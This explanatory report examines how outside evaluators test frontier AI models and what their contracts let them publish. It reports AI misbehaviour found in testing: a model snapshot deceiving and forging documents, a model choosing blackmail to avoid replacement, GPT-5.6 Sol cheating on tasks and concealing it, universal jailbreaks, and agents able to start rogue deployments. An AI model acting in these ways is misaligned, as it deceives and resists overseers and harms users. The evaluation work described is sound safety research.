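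There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no money from Anthropic, disclosed its internal disagreement and, according to Mowshowitz, had not anticipated the substantial acceleration it found. A sceptic could reply that METR raises money partly to track whether AI is improving itself, so a dramatic finding does it no harm. The finding undermined Anthropic's public account of its risks, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its products are improving twice as fast. We therefore cannot infer from Anthropic's tolerance of this result that it would tolerate one that threatened its revenue.

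Anthropic had a better reason for the redactions than most companies do. If METR had published exactly what was speeding up the research, other developers could have copied it, worsening the problem the study described. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to redact them, and an outsider cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction. On 15 October, Anthropic had written that it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, while keeping commercially sensitive details about computing power and training private. Three weeks later, readers got the conclusions and the reasoning, but much less of the evidence.

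### Anthropic's reply and the November filing

Anthropic did not dispute METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote on X the same day that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He said AI was making the company's research faster but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also said that the study was separate from the arrangement for embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in the autumn, and that it showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

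Anthropic's official position on its threshold was also changing. In the week METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, had not worked on the study and had seen only the redacted version. Cotra was therefore arguing from what a reader could infer from the published text, but the argument is not an independent check on METR.

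In the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a second amendment to its prospectus, it announced that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the system card covers only one model, while the filing covers the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole.

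METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's decision five days later, or the two organizations may have drawn similar conclusions from similar data. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic was already telling investors that the threshold was close, and it had been watching the same internal figures for longer than METR had.

METR and Anthropic also still disagreed about whether the models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold. METR thought they might have. Anthropic conceded in November that it had met the threshold, but only by looking ahead, which left its August rating formally intact.

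Outside critics concentrated on secrecy and delay. Brinsa was less interested in the speed-up, which Amodei had been warning about since September, than in how little of the evidence outsiders see and how late they see it. METR's judgement about the models of 15 July reached the public on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the pace of progress really had doubled, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 16 weeks as they used to in 32. Chicago's police could dismiss RAND's study because they had moved on to Version 5, and a developer whose progress is accelerating will have that excuse more and more often.

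Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have provided another outside check because it has the authority to request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August edition and suggested that it should next time. He also complained that Anthropic sometimes conceded an objection in one part of the report without changing the conclusion that the objection affected.

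Mowshowitz was more generous about the November study. He wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the study could not happen otherwise, and he praised Anthropic for allowing it. He proposed that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators would then have evidence that Anthropic had not selected for them, and if they kept it confidential, competitors could not use it to guide their own work.

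## Have outside evaluators' warnings changed which AI models are released?

METR's disputes with Anthropic were mostly about how to describe models that people were already using. An evaluator who finds a problem before release could have more influence, because the developer can still fix the model, change what it publishes or postpone the launch. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, developers fixed specific faults and revised documents after outside testing, but there is no public evidence that an evaluator's warning delayed any of these releases.

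### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Apollo examined an early snapshot of the model, saved during training, for sabotage and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal against its developers' wishes.

Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the model's system card. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some tests, the snapshot forged legal documents or tried to write self-spreading malware to undermine its developers. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But because the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful,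 Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Anthropic accepted most of this. It had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". It also gave reasons to think that Apollo's tests exaggerated the danger in ordinary use. Most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used a typical prompt for a helpful assistant, and some included obviously invented company names.

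Anthropic blamed most of the problem on the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before a conversation begins. It found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts, so it restored the dataset and made several other training changes. Early snapshots had almost always agreed to run deceptive apps, such as one selling sham medical products, but the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

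The model changed substantially after Apollo's test, but we can't tell how much was due to Apollo. Anthropic already knew about the behaviour and might have fixed it anyway. Apollo's report may still have made the work more urgent, or persuaded someone who doubted the internal results.

Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed, based on similar scenarios in its automated audits, that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models. But in one of Anthropic's own fictional scenarios, where the model could only accept replacement or blackmail an engineer, the final model chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic reported that such extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke, but more common than in earlier models. The blackmail scenario differed from Apollo's, so the result doesn't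 prove Anthropic wrong, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have provided much better evidence.

Apollo's advice against release applied to an earlier snapshot of the model, and Anthropic released a later version with many of the faults corrected. The public never learned whether Apollo would have changed its advice for that version. The advice also covered use inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe.

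The public learned of Apollo's advice because Anthropic published it on launch day, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later. Fortune also reported that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing reports on their own models. Anthropic deserves credit for quoting the harshest sentence in Apollo's summary, when it could have written only that outside testers had found problems in an early version and that it had since addressed them.

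### The review of gpt-oss

Anybody can download and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot take it back after release, so a warning beforehand is especially valuable. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, after asking outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst a malicious user could do with the larger one.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks, then measured how well it did. The company wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High", the level of danger at which OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

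The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and a one-hour question session. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests and could be carried out within 14 business days. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

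OpenAI reported in the system card that it had acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It added training examples in which the model had to find errors in laboratory procedures and created a new test of that skill from unpublished procedures. It also updated an old virology test and explained its assumptions about attackers with few resources.

OpenAI gave reasons for declining three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent:

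- It would not let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in every test. It had already tried this in some experiments and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- It would not drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, from its danger thresholds. A reviewer thought the test covered real-world problems imperfectly, but OpenAI said removing it would leave a major gap.
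- It would not measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. Its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used for testing, so it expected to learn little.

OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA may have mattered most. METR pointed out that o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had therefore kept the one test that supported a lower rating. Its reason was still good, because a model that cannot fix a failed experiment is less useful to an amateur. The new test also strengthened OpenAI's case, since every model OpenAI tried scored below the expert threshold.

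METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would make a model count as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what score would have led OpenAI to rate gpt-oss as High, or how close the model came.

The unresolved request about thresholds probably also explains why OpenAI and METR counted differently. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight and classed this request as partly addressed. They also described one adopted item differently. OpenAI wrote that it had added graphs for both its biology and cyber tests, showing how results improved with more attempts, but METR found them for only one of the tests.

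OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the reviewers identified "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed". This is broadly fair for the experiments but too generous for the thresholds. OpenAI also argues that having outsiders review its methods was more useful than having them run independent tests, because few have the computers and expertise for such large experiments. That is a good reason to commission a review, but it means the outsiders checked OpenAI's work without being able to reproduce it.

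The review improved the tests and the documents. OpenAI trained the altered versions only to measure risk, so better training data for them did not make the released models safer. The 14-day limit made it unlikely that the review would delay the launch, because reviewers could not formally recommend an important experiment that they thought would take two months.

### Eleven hours or 270?

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of many lengths.

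GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
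| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is below 20 hours under the first method and above 20 hours under the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

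METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. As in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR accepted a reassuring conclusion that the main measurement could not establish.

OpenAI presented this result in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, and repeated it in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. It labelled the passage as its own summary and linked to METR's full report. OpenAI disclosed the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the measurement was not robust, but left out all three estimates.

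Leaving out the estimates is defensible, since a headline figure of 11 or 270 hours would have been misleading. But reporting the range, a factor of about 24, would have shown readers how little the test had established. Readers who see only "not robust" might assume the uncertainty is much smaller.

OpenAI also suggested, as METR had not, that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a plausible explanation, and OpenAI's internal tests also pointed to it. Better instruction-following is an odd explanation for breaking a task's rules, unless the model puts the instruction to succeed above those rules.

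METR reported that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed this and told METR. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release could not rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to internal systems.

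OpenAI's summary of METR's report omitted both the praise and the warning. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI described the model fabricating research results and taking actions users had not authorized, so it did not hide the general problem. The summary was a mild case of reframing because it made the report sound simpler and somewhat less worrying. METR's full text was public, although OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information.

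OpenAI did not soften every evaluator's findings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift", meaning that the model made experts more capable, on biology tasks that could serve good or harmful purposes. OpenAI's summary of the work called the possible uplift "substantial", which is if anything a stronger word.

### Safeguards that broke in every round

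The most worrying outside result for GPT-5.6 came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers found universal jailbreaks in each of several rounds. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests. According to OpenAI, the testers often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbreaks let the model carry out long cyber tasks, apparently without making it less capable.

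OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI released the model to the general public on 9 July. It disclosed the institute's expectation deep in the system card, but not among the six points it called most important.

OpenAI had arguments for going ahead. The testers could see the exact policy wording and live feedback from the safeguards, which a real attacker could not, so their speed overstates how easy an attack would be. OpenAI also thought the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them, and that an attacker would have to get past several further barriers to cause severe harm. These are reasons to accept some jailbreaks, but they are a weaker answer to the institute's expectation that more would turn up, because after launch attackers would be looking for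 them too.

The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. As with Claude Opus 4, the developer said it had dealt with the fault, but the evaluator did not confirm the repair on the released version.

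At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and general release followed 13 days later. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. It did not attribute the delay to any outside evaluator's findings.

The limited preview also left time to publish more evidence. OpenAI added the institute's results on the model's abilities to the July system card. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

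### Why a private warning is hard to trace

| Warning or review | Change to the model | Change to the documents | Change to the release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic corrected the main fault, which it had also found itself | Anthropic printed Apollo's advice | No public evidence |
| METR, SecureBio and Kang on gpt-oss | No public evidence | OpenAI improved its tests, paper and system card | No public evidence |
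| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | No public evidence | OpenAI included a summary | No public evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks | OpenAI disclosed that more were likely | No public evidence; the US government asked for the limited preview |

The effect of the institute's jailbreaks on a product was the easiest to trace, because each one was a specific fault that OpenAI could reproduce and try to block. Apollo's advice was broader, and Anthropic was already working on the behaviour it concerned.

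Even changes to documents are hard for outsiders to follow, because they normally see only the final text. METR originally supported one of its points about gpt-oss by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a direct way to see what OpenAI had altered after the review.

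Delays are harder still to detect. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 10 May, an evaluator objects on 1 May, and the company spends two extra weeks on repairs and launches on 24 May. Unless someone discloses the original date, the launch appears to the public to be on schedule, just as it would if the company had ignored the objection and launched on 10 May.

An evaluator that publishes its own findings creates a dated record that anyone can compare with what the developer does next. On 28 September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If a private warning persuades a developer to abandon a model, the public may never learn of it, because developers do not normally publish system cards for models they never release.

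## What do contracts for evaluating frontier AI models allow the evaluator to publish?

An evaluator can publish a dated warning only if its contract with the developer allows it, and the public rarely sees those contracts. One of the fullest disclosures came on 19 November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers at the end of a blog post. METR has described the terms of several of its own projects, and those terms changed considerably during 2026.

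### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI calls the contract excerpts "illustrative". They seem to come from at least two agreements, because the evaluator is called the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Receiving Party" in another. Outsiders cannot tell which evaluator signed which version.

The publication clause lets evaluators use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, as long as the use is not commercial and discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information. But they must submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The printed passages set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing, so OpenAI can veto publication, whether or not it intends to. Betty Dong's Synthroid contract had the same effect because it required the company's written consent.

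OpenAI describes a narrower purpose in the post, saying it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are fair things to check. If the clause listed them as the only grounds for refusal, an evaluator could challenge a refusal made for any other reason. As printed, it doesn't, so the evaluator must trust OpenAI to keep to its own description. OpenAI points to reports it has approved, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on the earlier model o1 and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. These show that evaluators can get approval, but not whether OpenAI has refused other reports.

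The confidentiality clause covers both OpenAI's own secrets and the "Supplier Work Product", meaning whatever the evaluator produces. If an evaluator runs its own test with its own staff, the score is OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator must hold it "in strict confidence" and use it only to do the job for OpenAI. Taken literally, this would stop an evaluator from privately telling a government official about an alarming result.

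OpenAI has grounds for restricting some of what evaluators publish. It says non-disclosure agreements let it share the non-public information that evaluators need. Competitors could also use a score on an unreleased model to judge how far ahead OpenAI is, and a transcript may contain instructions for making something dangerous. These reasons support protecting particular facts, but the clause covers the evaluator's entire output.

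Releasing the model removes some of these restrictions. Under one passage, the outputs of "Non-Public Models" are confidential, as is anything the evaluator discovers by using them. These are models, including "versions and snapshots", that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Apollo advised against deploying Claude Opus 4 after testing an early snapshot that Anthropic never released. Under OpenAI's wording, results from a similar snapshot could stay confidential after the finished model went on sale.

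OpenAI lends some testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. These are among the best tools for measuring danger because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses dangerous questions. But OpenAI does not sell these versions, so the results could also remain confidential.

The terms of the contract are also confidential. An evaluator that accepted a veto could not tell readers so without OpenAI's permission. It also could not compare its terms with another evaluator's before signing, which weakens every evaluator's position in negotiations. Evaluators can now discuss the excerpts because OpenAI published them, but any terms an evaluator negotiated privately are still secret.

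### The exceptions, and the payment

Information stops being confidential if it becomes public through no fault of the evaluator. The evaluator may also use what it already knew or rightfully received from someone else. One version also exempts information that the evaluator's staff developed independently, provided they had no access to OpenAI's information.

In that version, confidentiality lapses after two years for everything except trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in little more than a year, so a finding withheld for two years would describe a model that few people still used.

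A more useful exception covers results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator whose contract includes it can repeat its tests on the public model after launch and report the results in a noncommercial publication. This doesn't help an evaluator who wants to warn people before launch. The exception appears in a different passage from the general requirement for approval, so some evaluators may not have it.

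Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A court could therefore obtain a suppressed finding, but only if someone knew enough to request it.

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. It promises that "No payment is ever contingent on the results", which rules out a bonus for a reassuring report. But the promise doesn't cover future contracts, so an evaluator that hopes to test later models could still lose income by reporting unfavorable results.

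### What approval changed in the GPT-5 report

METR published its GPT-5 report in August 2025 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Readers on the forum LessWrong later asked about the review, and Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of points on which METR had sought assurances from OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
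- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The list makes this statement more believable than a general assurance would be, but the cuts were not trivial. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and readers can't judge how much weight an answer deserves without seeing the exact wording. METR's conclusion about GPT-5 was also broadly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to fight it. The episode is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would use its power over a report that might delay a launch.

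### How METR's terms changed in 2026

METR has worked under several different arrangements since then.

| Publication or project | Could a company block it? | What could a company remove? | What could METR tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Yes, by withholding approval | Material it considered confidential | That a review took place, and later what METR cut |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could leave beforehand | Non-public information about itself | Whether missing facts were highly relevant to the conclusions |
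| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part | That Anthropic removed nothing |
| Review of Anthropic on automated R&D, 5 November 2026 | METR reports only a redaction right | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic cut anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Embedded work at Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |

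METR's review of 20 October appeared five days after Anthropic announced terms without a veto, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under older terms that included one. They disclosed the veto, which Anthropic did not use, and said they expected different terms in future. This lets readers discount the review if they wish. An unused veto may still make an evaluator more cautious while writing, and comparing drafts would not reveal that.

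On 14 October, METR published an approach to risk assessment whose central principle on transparency is redaction disclosure. METR was working under this approach by November. It applied the principle in the review of automated R&D and promised to describe every redaction important to its conclusions.

The evaluator can also assess redactions in the company's own documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) goes through the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and comments on the reason for each redaction. This is much more informative than a statement that something is missing, because readers learn whether an outsider who saw the passages found the reasons convincing.

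### The right to leave without a trace

The Frontier Risk Report was the most ambitious of these projects because it covered four rival companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment very hard to shut down.

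Before writing its public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

This let the companies control which facts were published, but not the text of the report. METR called the arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that had required it to submit certain reports for approval, but it also acknowledged weaknesses. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it said was a subjective judgement, and some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told.

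The more serious weakness was that any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before it approved its first non-public fact for publication. Because METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could read METR's assessment of it and then decide whether to stay.

If a company can withdraw from an evaluation before publication, it can keep its results out of the public report as effectively as if it had a veto over them. Suppose five companies join a project, and one withdraws after learning from its private report that its monitoring is far worse than the others'. The public report then covers only the four better companies, and readers conclude that the industry is in reasonable shape, even though the evaluator kept full control of the text and each sentence may be accurate.

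There is no evidence that any company used the silent exit, but it was designed so that a departure would leave no evidence. METR offered it to maintain good working relationships, in a process that had no established template. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, since a company's lawyers might otherwise have refused to let it join. It would be a weaker defence of the repeat that METR tentatively planned for late 2026. Naming the participants at the start would solve most of the problem, because everyone would then know if a company left.

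### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic's newer terms favour the evaluator more than any others these companies have described. The company had promised stronger outside assessment in September. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

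EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

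Сизов reports that Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

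The right to say that a redaction was unnecessary goes beyond the ordinary right to disclose that one was made. If an evaluator can say only that something was removed, readers have to guess why. If it can add that it thinks the removal was unnecessary, the company has to weigh the embarrassment of that statement against the value of keeping the information secret.

Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement well, because it takes no payment from developers and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator to achieve, because testing an unreleased model requires its owner's help.

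Even narrow categories can cover important evidence. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the November study of its acceleration. That study was separate from the embedded arrangement, so the cuts do not show how the October terms will work. But if "how we design and train models" turns out to be one of the narrow categories, Anthropic might be able to make many of the same cuts again.

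### What happens when someone asks for the missing pages

British MPs knew there was omitted information they could request because the redactions to METR's study had been disclosed. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the study. In a reply a week later, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers.

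Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. The committee therefore learned why the evidence was missing and that Anthropic did not dispute the result, but it could not check anything itself. Disclosing redactions lets people ask better questions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer them.

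Brinsa summarized the November arrangement as METR controlling its conclusions and Anthropic controlling the evidence. That might be tolerable in an established field like accounting. An accountant can state that a company's books are in order without publishing every invoice, because accountants share detailed rules about what "in order" means.

AI safety has no such rules yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Talk of "auditing" is therefore premature. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, six weeks before METR published a study that depended heavily on METR's own judgement. The argument is a good one. Two competent evaluators could look at the same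 logs and disagree, so readers need the logs, or at least a second evaluator who has seen them.

### Permission to complain about the terms

OpenAI's terms have also changed since 2025. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with the research organizations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The headings in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, that last phrase usually means the time a company gets to fix a fault before anyone publishes it.

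OpenAI's embedded assessments are short and limited in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the pilot was much more restricted than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. No evaluator could have enforced the pledge, because it was a public statement, not a term in any contract.

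Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI did agree to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They are nearly the opposite of the 2025 clause that made the contract's terms confidential.

Apollo had used them by 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, to say publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch them doing so.

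Without this right, Apollo might have published a report in the spring saying it had found no conclusive evidence of a problem, and readers could easily have taken that as good news. Readers now know in advance that an inconclusive result may be due to Apollo's limited access. The complaint did not get Apollo more access, but it made an evaluation done with limited access less useful to OpenAI for reassuring readers.

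### Attempts at a common standard

These deals were negotiated separately, so an evaluator with little bargaining power may get much worse terms than METR or Apollo. A shared minimum would help, because if many evaluators refused to work below it, a developer could not easily replace a demanding evaluator with a compliant one. Medical journals tried a similar approach in 2001, when drug companies could take a trial away from any university that insisted on the right to publish. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed.

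A voluntary standard depends on evaluators being willing to turn down work that does not meet it. Nonprofits that do not need the money may follow it, but a consulting firm with many other contracts to protect has more reason to accept the developer's terms.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guidance reflects the developers' perspective. Of the benefits it lists, only public confirmation of a developer's claims requires an evaluator who is free to publish. A developer can get an independent method and extra expertise from a private report.

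### One dangerous result under four contracts

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in three weeks. Under the developer's safety policy, a model needs extra safeguards if it correctly answers at least 60% of 100 questions about fixing failed biology experiments. The model scored 52% on the developer's own test. An outside evaluator gets a score of 71% and discovers from internal logs that the developer's test had been cutting the model off before it finished. The evaluator drafts a report with its conclusion, the score and the reason the two results differ.

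| Developer's power over the report | What it can do | What the public learns before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuse permission for any reason | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |
| Approval limited to accuracy and confidentiality | Correct mistakes and hold back confidential facts | Possibly nothing, if results from an unreleased model count as confidential |
| Redaction with disclosure | Remove specified non-public facts, but not stop the report | That the evaluator has reached a conclusion which depends on missing evidence, and perhaps that the model crossed the threshold |
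| Notice only | Comment before publication | The conclusion, both scores and the reason they differ |

When a company may withhold approval only on grounds of accuracy or confidentiality, the effect of that limit depends on how the contract defines "confidential". Under the definitions OpenAI printed in 2025, the evaluator's own score is confidential, so a company reviewer acting in good faith could apply the rules correctly and still keep the whole finding secret until launch day.

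How much the developer can redact also depends on the contract's definition of confidential information. If the developer may redact "any non-public information", it could remove the score and the logs, and might argue that the verdict was non-public too. The evaluator could then say little more than that its findings depended on something readers cannot see. Under categories like those Anthropic announced in October, the 71% score would probably survive, because a test score is not customer data, legal advice or a description of the model's design.

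Contracts that require the evaluator only to notify the developer before publishing give the public the most information, but the developer can still limit what is published. In METR's May pilot, the companies had no control over the text but had already approved each non-public fact in it. A developer with that arrangement could refuse to release the 71% figure, or read its private report and then withdraw.

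The developer's comments can be valuable even when the evaluator is free to reject them. For example, the developer might point out that 30 of the 100 questions had leaked onto the internet, where the model could have learned the answers, and that the model got all 30 right. If the model answered 41 of the other 70 correctly, or 59%, it would fall just under the threshold, and an evaluator that published without asking for comments would have raised a false alarm, or at least a premature one. A week's notice, without a veto, is enough to catch a mistake like this.

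### Pressures that no publication clause removes

An evaluator whose contract lets it publish freely may still want the developer to invite it back. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped giving METR access, METR could still test their public models and publish whatever it liked, but it would lose the chance to see models before release or models the company never releases.

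METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on companies affects its work. In the May report, it wrote that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases dropped a criticism of a company that it could not fully defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

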